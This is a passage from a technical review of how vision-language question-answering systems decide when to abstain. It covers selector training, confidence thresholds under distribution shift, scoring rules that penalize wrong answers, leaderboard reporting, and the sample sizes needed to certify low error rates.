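They also proposed a new way to train a selector. A selector has to see the answering model make mistakes, but a model makes too few on questions it has already trained on. CLIP-ViL, for example, scored 87.4% on its training questions and 70.7% on new ones. Setting some questions aside for the selector avoids this but leaves less data for the answering model. "Learning from your peers" uses all the data for both:

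1. Split the training questions into ten parts, with no image in more than one part.
2. Train ten copies of the answering model, the "peers", each on a different nine parts.
3. Let each peer answer the part it has not seen, and mark its answers.
4. Train the final answering model on all ten parts, and train its selector to predict the peers' marks.

The selector therefore learns which questions are hard for models of this kind. Only the final model and its selector run when users ask questions. The table gives C@1, with the threshold still chosen in hindsight. OFA-Large is newer and more accurate than CLIP-ViL.

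| Model | Source of confidence | C@1, familiar only | C@1, 10% adversarial | C@1, 50% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | Own probabilities | 5.5% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| CLIP-ViL | Selector, model's own marks | 6.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP-ViL | Selector, peers' marks | 18.4% | 15.2% | 3.4% |
| OFA-Large | Own probabilities | 16.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| OFA-Large | Selector, model's own marks | 31.5% | 22.7% | 1.0% |
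| OFA-Large | Selector, peers' marks | 32.9% | 25.4% | 3.5% |

The paper presents 32.9% as double the previous best of 15.8%, but most of that gain comes from using a better model to answer the questions. The 15.8% was for CLIP-ViL, which reaches 18.4% with the new training. The peers' marks helped CLIP-ViL most, because it had memorised more of its training data.

A few unfamiliar questions reduced coverage far more than accuracy. When one question in ten was adversarial, OFA-Large's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.8%. Its C@1 coverage, based on its own probabilities, fell from 16.3% to 1.3%.

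Training the selector on other unfamiliar data did not help, although it had in Kamath and colleagues' test on text. When Dancette and colleagues added questions from VizWiz and from a dataset that requires outside knowledge to its training data, the C@1 of OFA-Base, a smaller model, fell from 19.0% to 18.5% on the mixture with 10% adversarial questions.

How well a threshold works depends on the kind of shift as well as its effect on accuracy. With half the questions from AdVQA, OFA-Base was 59.6% accurate and its C@1 was 4.0%. With half from VizWiz instead, accuracy was lower, at 48.1%, but C@1 was higher, at 11.8%. Dancette and colleagues point out that blind people's photographs look very different from those in VQA v2, which makes them easier for a model to distinguish from familiar inputs. An adversarial question about an ordinary photograph is harder to distinguish.

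### A 1% threshold with one adversarial question in ten

Dancette and colleagues then fixed the thresholds in advance, using about 22,000 VQA v2 questions. On new questions from the same dataset, thresholds set for 1% risk produced actual risks of 0.72% to 1.18%, depending on the model and confidence score. Choosing a threshold beforehand works reasonably well when the new questions are similar to those used to set it.

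The next table shows results for OFA-Large, with the selector trained on peers' marks, when 10% of the questions are adversarial. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published averages.

| Intended risk | Risk, familiar only | Risk, 10% adversarial | Adversarial questions answered | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1.47% | about 7% | about 23% |
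| 5% | 4.99% | 6.29% | about 29% | about 31% |
| 10% | 10.05% | 11.99% | about 58% | about 36% |

At the 1% setting, the selector let through about 7% of the harder, adversarial questions, compared with 33% of the familiar ones. But the adversarial answers that got through were wrong about 23 times as often as the familiar ones, so they accounted for roughly a third of the errors despite being only about 2% of all the answers given.

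A stricter threshold would have brought the risk back to 1% by reducing coverage from 30.2% to 25.4%. To find that threshold, the developer would need marked answers to the new questions.

### The more accurate model lost more

Dancette and colleagues also scored the fixed thresholds by effective reliability, which rewards correct answers, subtracts a set penalty for wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining. They chose each threshold on VQA v2 to maximise this score. The table shows results for a penalty of 100 per wrong answer and selectors trained on peers' marks.

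| Adversarial share | OFA-Large, accuracy | CLIP-ViL, accuracy | OFA-Large, effective reliability | CLIP-ViL, effective reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8% | 70.7% | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 74.8% | 67.1% | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| 33% | 67.8% | 59.3% | −12.9 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 62.9% | 53.8% | −29.5 | 0.0 |
| 67% | 57.5% | 47.9% | −44.5 | −0.9 |

OFA-Large was more accurate than CLIP-ViL on every mixture. But once a third of the questions were adversarial, it did worse than CLIP-ViL and scored below zero, the score of a system that never answers. Dancette and colleagues conclude that the better a model is on familiar questions, the more it loses when its threshold is applied to unfamiliar ones.

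That rule is based on three models, and their ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, OFA-Large stays ahead on every mixture. With a penalty of 10, it is ahead when 33% of the questions are adversarial and falls just behind at 50%. CLIP-ViL's advantage at a penalty of 100 comes partly from answering fewer questions. Still, someone who needs errors to be very rare would have been wrong to choose the more accurate model here.

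### Fewer video frames, same error rate

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (January 2026) changed the evidence but kept the questions the same. Ortiz tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions from NExT-QA, a benchmark about short videos. The model saw up to 18 frames of each video and stated a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Ortiz then tried 25 confidence thresholds across that range.

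With 18 frames, raising the threshold steadily lowered the risk. At a threshold of 0, the system answered 98.7% of the questions with 23.6% risk. At 0.71, it answered 63.7% with 9.4% risk. At 0.92, it gave 52 answers, one of them wrong, but 52 answers are too few to test a 1% risk limit. The model's confidence scores also clustered at a few values, such as 0.7 and 0.9, so many thresholds gave almost the same result. For example, moving from 0.71 to 0.83 removed only two answers.

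Ortiz then cut the video to six frames and kept the threshold at 0.71. Risk was 9.3%, almost exactly as before, so the threshold still controlled the error rate. But the model answered fewer questions, with coverage falling to 53.7%.

Ortiz nevertheless considers this a failure, because the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 even though two-thirds of the frames were gone. That standard is too strict, because many frames in a short video repeat each other. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%, so there was little reason for confidence to fall by much more.

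Other results support the concern better. When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy in a separate test with token probabilities fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the chosen answer only went from 0.871 to 0.861. The steady overall risk also hides differences between types of question:

| Question type | Answers given, 18 frames | Wrong | Answers given, 6 frames | Wrong |
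|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why or how something happened | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Order of events | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| What is visible | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |

On questions about what is visible, the system gave as many answers with six frames but made almost twice as many errors. The numbers are small, so chance could explain much of this. But if the pattern is real, someone who mainly asks such questions would get more errors from a threshold that looks safe on average.

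### One threshold on five new datasets

Rodriguez and Rohrbach ran a broader test of SIEVES, their selector that also checks the image regions the answering model used. They chose thresholds on 3,695 answers from Pixel-Reasoner, then applied them unchanged to o3's answers on five other datasets, so both the questions and the answering model were new. The table shows the results with a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer.

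| Test set | Correctness-only: coverage, risk | SIEVES: coverage, risk | Correctness-only: effective reliability | SIEVES: effective reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 16%, 20% | 18%, 4% | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| HR-Bench-8k | 15%, 10% | 21%, 5% | 10.4 | 17.9 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 11%, 16% | 11%, 13% | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| VizWiz | 15%, 29% | 21%, 23% | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| AdVQA | 20%, 20% | 30%, 17% | 8.4 | 14.3 |
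| Mean | | | 6.6 | 12.2 |

SIEVES did better on all five datasets, so its advantage does not depend on choosing the threshold in hindsight. But the threshold did not produce a predictable error rate. The same setting gave 4% risk on V* Bench and 23% on VizWiz, where any answer to an unanswerable question counts as an error. A developer who tested the system only on V* Bench would have badly underestimated the error rate for blind users, who asked the questions in VizWiz.

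Stricter settings did not solve this. With a penalty of 100, one wrong answer cancels out 100 correct ones, so the threshold should admit only answers that are almost certainly right. On VizWiz, the SIEVES threshold for that penalty let through 23 answers, three of them wrong. On AdVQA it let through about 190, of which about 17 were wrong. Mean effective reliability was −4.0 for SIEVES and −0.2 for the correctness-only selector, which gave almost no answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach accept that their results do not establish that risk is controlled on unfamiliar data.

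### Compressed models

The input can stay the same while the developer changes the model. Quantization makes a model smaller by storing its weights with fewer bits, for example so that it can run on a phone. Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, compressed two open models with two methods. HQQ works from the weights alone, while MBQ also uses 128 sample inputs to decide how to round them. These results are for VQA v2, with the threshold chosen in hindsight:

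| Model | Version | Accuracy | C@1, own probabilities | C@1, trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 16-bit original | 83.0% | 42.6% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4-bit, MBQ | 82.5% | 41.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3-bit, MBQ | 81.2% | 37.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3-bit, HQQ | 80.1% | 21.2% | 37.1% |
| Idefics3-8B | 16-bit original | 79.3% | 23.6% | 36.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 4-bit, MBQ | 78.1% | 18.0% | 32.9% |
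| Idefics3-8B | 3-bit, HQQ | 64.0% | 0.1% | 7.0% |

Compressing Qwen2-VL to 3 bits with HQQ reduced its accuracy by 2.9 points and halved its coverage (C@1). A developer who checked only accuracy might accept that version. A trained selector recovered most of the lost coverage. Compressing to 4 bits with MBQ did little harm and reduced memory use by about 75%.

Kurz and colleagues also tested the shift from VQA v2 to AdVQA and VizWiz. Compressed models got worse roughly in proportion to what they had already lost on familiar questions. The selector delayed the collapse under severe shifts but did not prevent it. A developer in a hurry would be most likely to make the mistake of keeping the original model's threshold after compression, but the study does not report the error rate in that case.

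### Corrupted and mismatched medical input

*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* tests four medical models on chest X-rays, CT scans and photographs of the retina, with the image corrupted, noise added to the text, or the question paired with the wrong image. Performance fell sharply, and entropy was only weakly related to whether an answer was right. A threshold on entropy would therefore be a poor filter even if someone reset it for the damaged images.

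A small network that reads the model's internal state improved AUROC by up to 6 to 8 points over entropy, and needed fewer than 500 labelled examples to adapt. The paper also separates two responses that a single threshold combines. The system asks for a better input if the image or text is damaged, and abstains if the case itself is uncertain. This is useful in a clinic, where staff can often repeat a scan. The improvement in AUROC does not show whether a threshold set on clean images would give the same error rate on corrupted ones.

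When the decisive part of an image is missing, the prompt can matter as much as the score in whether a model abstains. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the skin lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model abstained in 12% of cases when it answered directly and in 72% when it had to describe the image first.

### Which changes researchers have tested

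| Change | Study | Threshold fixed before the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions about ordinary photographs | Dancette and colleagues; Rodriguez and Rohrbach | Yes |
| Blind people's photographs | Rodriguez and Rohrbach | Yes |
| Very large images, satellite images, charts | Rodriguez and Rohrbach | Yes |
| A different answering model | Rodriguez and Rohrbach | Yes, but the questions changed too |
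| Fewer video frames | Ortiz | Yes, on the same questions |
| A compressed model | Kurz and colleagues | No reported test of keeping the old threshold |
| Corrupted or mismatched medical input | *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* | No reported test |

None of these studies tests a fixed threshold on questions in another language, as users' questions gradually change, or after the answering model is updated while the questions stay the same. The newest model in the fixed-threshold tests is Gemini-3-Pro, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach report its results only averaged with those of o3 and Pixel-Reasoner.

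## What scoring rule would stop rewarding guesses?

A scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers would give developers a reason to set a confidence threshold. Most benchmarks don't, because they give zero for both a wrong answer and no answer. To choose the threshold, a developer has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and errors and abstentions both earn 0, the expected score is p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

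If a wrong answer costs c points, the expected score for answering becomes

p − c · (1 − p).

This is better than the zero for abstaining only if

p > c / (1 + c).

| Penalty c | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score of a random guess among four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 |
| 10 | 90.9% | −7.25 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −74.75 |

Chow's rule gives the same cut-off if the loss from a rejection, ε, is 1/(1 + c). The cut-off applies to each answer separately, so it is stricter than a risk limit of the same size. A system with a 1% risk limit can give some answers that have a 5% chance of being wrong, as long as its other answers are safe enough to keep the overall risk within the limit. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, each of those 5% answers lowers the expected score by about four points.

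A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model answers every question and gets 90% right. Another gets 70% right and 2% wrong, and abstains on the other 28%. With a penalty of c = 10 per wrong answer, the first scores 0.90 − 10 · 0.10 = −0.10 and the second scores 0.70 − 10 · 0.02 = 0.50.

| Penalty c | Answers everything, 90% right | Abstains on 28%, 70% right |
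|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | −9.10 | −1.30 |

The second model gives 20 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the first and makes 8 fewer errors. It scores higher if the penalty for an error is more than 20/8, or 2.5 points. At a penalty of 100, a program that never answers would score higher than both models.

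### Effective reliability

Effective reliability, which Dancette and colleagues used to compare fixed thresholds, is a score of this kind. Whitehead and colleagues introduced it to visual question answering in 2022. With partial credit, the score for a question is

- the answer's credit, if the system answers and earns any credit;
- −c, if the system answers and earns none;
- 0, if the system abstains.

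The final score is the average over all questions. It cannot exceed the model's accuracy, and it equals accuracy if the system abstains on exactly the questions where its answer would earn no credit. Whitehead and colleagues chose the threshold for each penalty on a separate set of questions, so these scores, unlike coverage at a fixed risk, are not best cases. The table shows the results for CLIP-ViL, multiplied by 100.

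| How CLIP-ViL decides when to answer | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 47.7 | −153.3 | −2,162.8 |
| Own probabilities | 54.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| Vector scaling | 55.0 | 23.2 | 5.3 |
| Trained selector | 55.5 | 25.9 | 8.0 |
| Perfect abstention | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

When CLIP-ViL answered every question, about 22% of its answers earned no credit, and at a penalty of 100 the deductions far outweighed the credit for its correct answers. The trained selector kept the score positive by answering fewer questions. It answered 79.1% of them at a penalty of 1, 39.6% at 10 and 11.4% at 100, where the risk was 0.6%. At a penalty of 100, it still earned only 8.0 of the 70.0 points possible with perfect abstention.

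A high penalty also magnifies the effect of marking errors, although Whitehead and colleagues found few of them when they checked answers by hand. For one copy of CLIP-ViL with a selector, the published percentages imply that 47 answers received the penalty of 100 and that six of those were acceptable. Treating the six as abstentions raised the score from 8.74 to 9.31, even though the test had about 106,000 questions. The ranking of the selection methods did not change.

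The rule can fail to penalize a wrong answer when annotators disagree. In the milk carton example, the wrong date "march 2" still scores 0.9 with no penalty, even at c = 100.

### The argument for changing the main benchmarks

Kalai, Nachum and two co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that mainstream benchmarks should penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Their preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, appeared in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

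The paper's argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no learnable pattern. Under the paper's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model will give a false answer to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. But developers choose their data, methods and models partly by headline scores, most of which measure accuracy. A method that replaces doubtful guesses with abstentions loses some lucky correct answers. This lowers the score, which gives developers a reason not to use the method. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more tests for false statements won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

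The argument about incentives depends only on the scoring, so it applies equally to questions about images. The argument about birthdays is harder to apply to them, because misreading a date stamp is a different kind of mistake from getting a date wrong because the model never learned it.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may get fewer points than a fair reply with factual errors. The survey provides little evidence about multimodal tests, since only Humanity's Last Exam has a substantial number of image questions.

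Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a substitute for a penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered every question incorrectly and stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

Tests of two OpenAI models show that accuracy can be misleading. Kalai and colleagues tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with only the questions and then with an added instruction never to abstain.

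| Prompt | Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| "Never abstain" | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| "Never abstain" | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 per error would put GPT-5-mini first. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining rather than from weaker knowledge.

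### Stating the penalty in the question

A model should abstain more often when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 than when it is 1, so it can't reliably choose the right level of caution if the penalty is hidden. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question comes with its scoring rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT among the human exams that have penalized wrong answers and told candidates so.

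The rule can also give partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t. Setting t to 0.75 creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for an error and giving 0 for abstaining.

The *Nature* version tests whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. Each cell below gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

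| Model | Plain question, c = 0 | Plain question, c = 1 | Rule stated, c = 0 | Rule stated, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's score when only accuracy counts, but raises it when wrong answers carry a penalty of 1, even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. So the penalty is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating it in the question raised scores further, by up to 0.20 without the safeguard and 0.05 with it.

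The gains in the third column come from a different procedure, in which the safeguard picked the better of the two answers when the rule required the model to always answer. They do not show that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy.

All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. The experiment shows which scoring rule would favour a safeguard, but it does not test whether developers working under that rule would build more reliable models, and it included no images.

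### Leaderboards that charge for errors

The company Artificial Analysis runs a leaderboard that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason for the penalty. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to c = 1. The test covers factual recall and has no images.

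Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, does not have the highest net score. The published figures make it possible to work out roughly how often each model was wrong:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score |
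|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also nearly five times as many wrong ones. At c = 10, Gemini 4 Carbon's score would still be positive, at about 0.13 points per question, while Claude Fable 5.1's would be about −1.5.

Penalties count for less in the company's overall ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of its Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. VentureBeat reported that an earlier version of the index weighted each at 6.25%. The index excludes the company's visual tests. It does include a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 272 of which contain an image, but the scoring for that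 set does not penalize errors.

A 2025 contest penalized wrong answers to questions about images. Its benchmark, described in *CRAG-MM* (2025), has 6,500 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations, mostly about pictures like those a wearer of smart glasses would take. Systems could look up information before answering. *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that each single question scored 1 for a perfect answer, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. The average score decided the ranking. Straightforward systems and the best industry systems both scored 32% on single questions.

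About 1,000 people took part. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes the method of the team that won the grand prize for first-person images. The method has two parts, retrieval and hallucination control. This is what we would expect if Kalai and colleagues are right, but one team's design is only weak evidence that penalties change what developers build.

Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have also fallen. VentureBeat reported 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on the current version. The questions have changed since then, and Google may have had other reasons to make its models more cautious, so the leaderboard may not have caused the improvement.

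### No single penalty suits everyone

Kalai and colleagues accept that how serious an error is depends on the situation, and they compare making up an acronym with misstating how much weight an elevator can carry. Artificial Analysis (2025) adds that a failed attempt can be useful in some work, such as coding, and that the case for penalties is clearest for factual knowledge.

The choice of penalty can decide which model comes first. In the earlier AA-Omniscience results, Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by a net score of 13 to 10. Gemini was right on 54% of the questions and wrong on about 40%, while Claude was right on 43% and wrong on about 33%, so any penalty above about 1.5 would have put Claude first. A company that publishes only the result for c = 1 therefore chooses a penalty for users who may need a different one.

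Open rubrics partly solve this problem, because a benchmark can ask the same questions under several stated penalties. But as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely tell a model how bad an error would be for them. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and does not tell them the penalty. The penalty is 4, which gives a cut-off of 80%. This measures how cautious a product is by default, which is what most users will encounter, but the score is useful only to people for whom an error is about four times as bad as a correct answer is good.

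There is also no agreed way to score a hedged answer. A reply such as "probably 12 March, but the last digit is blurred" is more useful than a bare date or "I don't know", but it fits none of the three categories. Kalai and colleagues call the categories deliberately simple and would like future tests to handle such replies.

### Learning the wording instead of the stakes

A model could learn to abstain when a prompt looks like a test with penalties, without becoming more reliable anywhere else. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It used Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of four small open language models. The questions were short and factual, without images.

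Moon separately varied the stated threshold and whether the prompt included a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, adding that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less often. The models responded to the explicit option to abstain, but hardly at all to the penalty for a mistake. Models may have responded to Madhusudhan and colleagues' stricter prompt for image questions in the same way.

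The models might have ignored the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. Moon therefore told them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31 on this test, but their abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only about three points as the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

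Training on stated thresholds had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tried others:

| Stated threshold | In training? | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 17% |
| 50% | Yes | 31% |
| 60% | No | 4% |
| 75% | No | 1% |
| 90% | Yes | 0% |

The model should have answered the most questions at the 30% threshold, but it answered fewer at 30% than at 50%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 75% from 1% to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same sentence made it answer 93% again. A benchmark with fixed wording would not reveal this weakness.

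These results don't show that stated penalties fail in general. The same training helped another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, score above zero at a threshold it had not seen, and the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the penalty rose. But an evaluation has to vary the penalty and the wording independently to show whether a model is responding to the penalty itself.

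A program outside the model can also apply the threshold. Moon did this with P(true), after recalibrating it on marked answers to the test questions. At a 50% threshold, this system answered 46% of the questions and was right on 71% of those. The models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7%, so they scored lower even though 82% of their answers were right.

Raising a confidence threshold applied outside the model never makes a system answer more questions, but the threshold still depends on good confidence scores. When Moon recalibrated a system on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another, the system scored lower than one that never answers. Dancette and colleagues' fixed thresholds failed in a similar way on adversarial image questions.

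### One score for two abilities

A penalized score still combines how much a model knows with how well it decides when to answer. At c = 10, the model that is right on 70% of questions and wrong on 2% scores 0.50, and so does a model that is right on 50% and abstains on the rest. The first needs to eliminate a few confident errors, while the second needs to answer more questions correctly.

Low scores are just as ambiguous. Without the "I abstain" line, all 12 of Moon's model versions scored below zero at a 75% threshold. But the OLMo 3 versions abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions, while the Tulu 3 versions abstained on only 5% or 6%. When they had to answer every question, the 12 versions got 35% to 61% right. A negative score could therefore come from not knowing the answers, from choosing badly when to answer, or from both.

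Reporting accuracy and hallucination rate separately makes this easier to see, but neither figure is enough by itself. A program that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three models on net score. The leaderboard's formulas imply that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

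## What should a multimodal leaderboard report?

If a leaderboard reports only accuracy, users can't tell how many questions a model can answer at a risk they can accept. Most of the missing figures require little extra computation if the organisers save a confidence score with every answer. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, point out that evaluations already record a prediction and a mark for each question, and that leaderboards reduce these records to a single score.

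Rodriguez and Rohrbach already publish much of what a fuller table needs. Their main results give accuracy, coverage at one strict risk limit, average coverage over seven limits, and AURC, but not AUROC or the highest coverage a model's accuracy would allow.

### A specimen entry

The model and all the figures in this entry are invented. The benchmark has 5,000 answerable questions.

| Model (invented) | Accuracy | AUROC | C@1 (ceiling) | C@5 (ceiling) | C@10 (ceiling) | Confidence score | Extra cost per question |
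|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example-VLM | 88.0% | 0.78 | 22% (88.9%) | 61% (92.6%) | 94% (97.8%) | Separate selector that reads the image, question and answer | One run of a small model |

Accuracy is the right figure for anyone who needs an answer to every question, and it also sets the ceiling on coverage at each risk level. Printing each ceiling beside the actual coverage shows which improvement would help most. Better ranking could add little coverage for Example-VLM at 10% risk, where it is within four points of its ceiling, but a great deal at 1% risk, where it is 67 points short.

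The entry needs to report coverage at several risk limits because users differ in how many errors they can accept. These limits should be below the model's overall error rate, here 12%, since any higher limit gives 100% coverage. AUROC describes the whole ranking and is more stable than coverage at 1% risk (C@1), which can drop sharply if the model makes one more confident error.

Coverage depends on both the model and its confidence score, so the entry has to specify which score was used. The compute required matters too, because some scores need ten extra runs of the model. Organisers should choose the score using questions outside the test set. If they try several scores on the test questions and publish the best result, it will overstate the performance users can expect.

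C@r has a similar problem, because it uses the best threshold in hindsight. The entry therefore also needs results with a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the organisers set one for 5% risk on another 5,000 questions, then apply it to three test sets:

| Test set (invented results) | Questions | Answered | Wrong | Risk | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5,000 | 2,850 (57%) | 120 | 4.2% | 4.9% |
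| Shifted | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 72 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Unanswerable | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 240 | 100% | – |

The upper limit is the highest true risk consistent with the result at 95% confidence. The shifted questions show that someone with unfamiliar images could get twice as many errors per answer. Users can combine the rows to match their own mix of questions because the unanswerable ones are reported separately. If one question in twenty is unanswerable and the rest are familiar, the risk rises from 4.2% to 6.3%.

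### How many answers show that errors are rare

If a system has a true risk of r, the chance that it gives n independent answers without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, n has to be large enough that a system with a 1% risk would have at most a 5% chance of making no errors:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The system must therefore give 299 answers without an error. If it makes any errors, it needs more answers:

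| Errors | Answers needed to show risk below 1% | Answers needed to show risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 208 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 336 |

A good system can fail this test by chance. A system with a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error.

The true risk can be higher than an observed risk of 1%. Example-VLM's C@1 of 22% represents 1,100 answers with 11 errors, so the upper limit on its true risk is about 1.65%. Even this limit is too low, because the calculation assumes that someone fixed the threshold before seeing the results.

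Only the questions a system answers count towards the 299, so a system that often abstains needs a much larger benchmark. The next table shows the lowest coverage that would give 299 answers on some current benchmarks. POPE asks whether an object is in a photograph, and TextVQA asks about text in photographs.

| Benchmark | Questions | Coverage needed for 299 answers |
|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 191 | Impossible |
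| HR-Bench-8k | 800 | 37.4% |
| MMStar | 1,500 | 19.9% |

| POPE, one variant | 3,000 | 10.0% |
| VizWiz | 4,319 | 6.9% |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 6.0% |
| AdVQA | 10,000 | 3.0% |
| VQA v2, Whitehead and colleagues' test part | 106,338 | 0.3% |

A model that answered all 191 V* Bench questions correctly would still have an upper limit of 1.6% on its error rate. Gemini-3-Pro's C@1 on HR-Bench-8k is based on 115 answers with one error, which gives an upper limit of 4.1%. That limit would be higher if it accounted for the threshold being chosen in hindsight.

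The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Each variant of POPE has 3,000 questions about only 500 images, so one confusing photograph can cause several errors. Running the same questions five times doesn't make up for a small benchmark, because a model may repeat its mistakes.

### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method uses a similar calculation to choose a threshold. It starts with a trained model, a confidence score, a target risk, an allowed probability of failure δ, and m new labelled questions. It then searches for a threshold:

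1. Sort the questions by confidence and try the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the n answers above the threshold and the k errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true risk.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more answers. Otherwise try a higher one.
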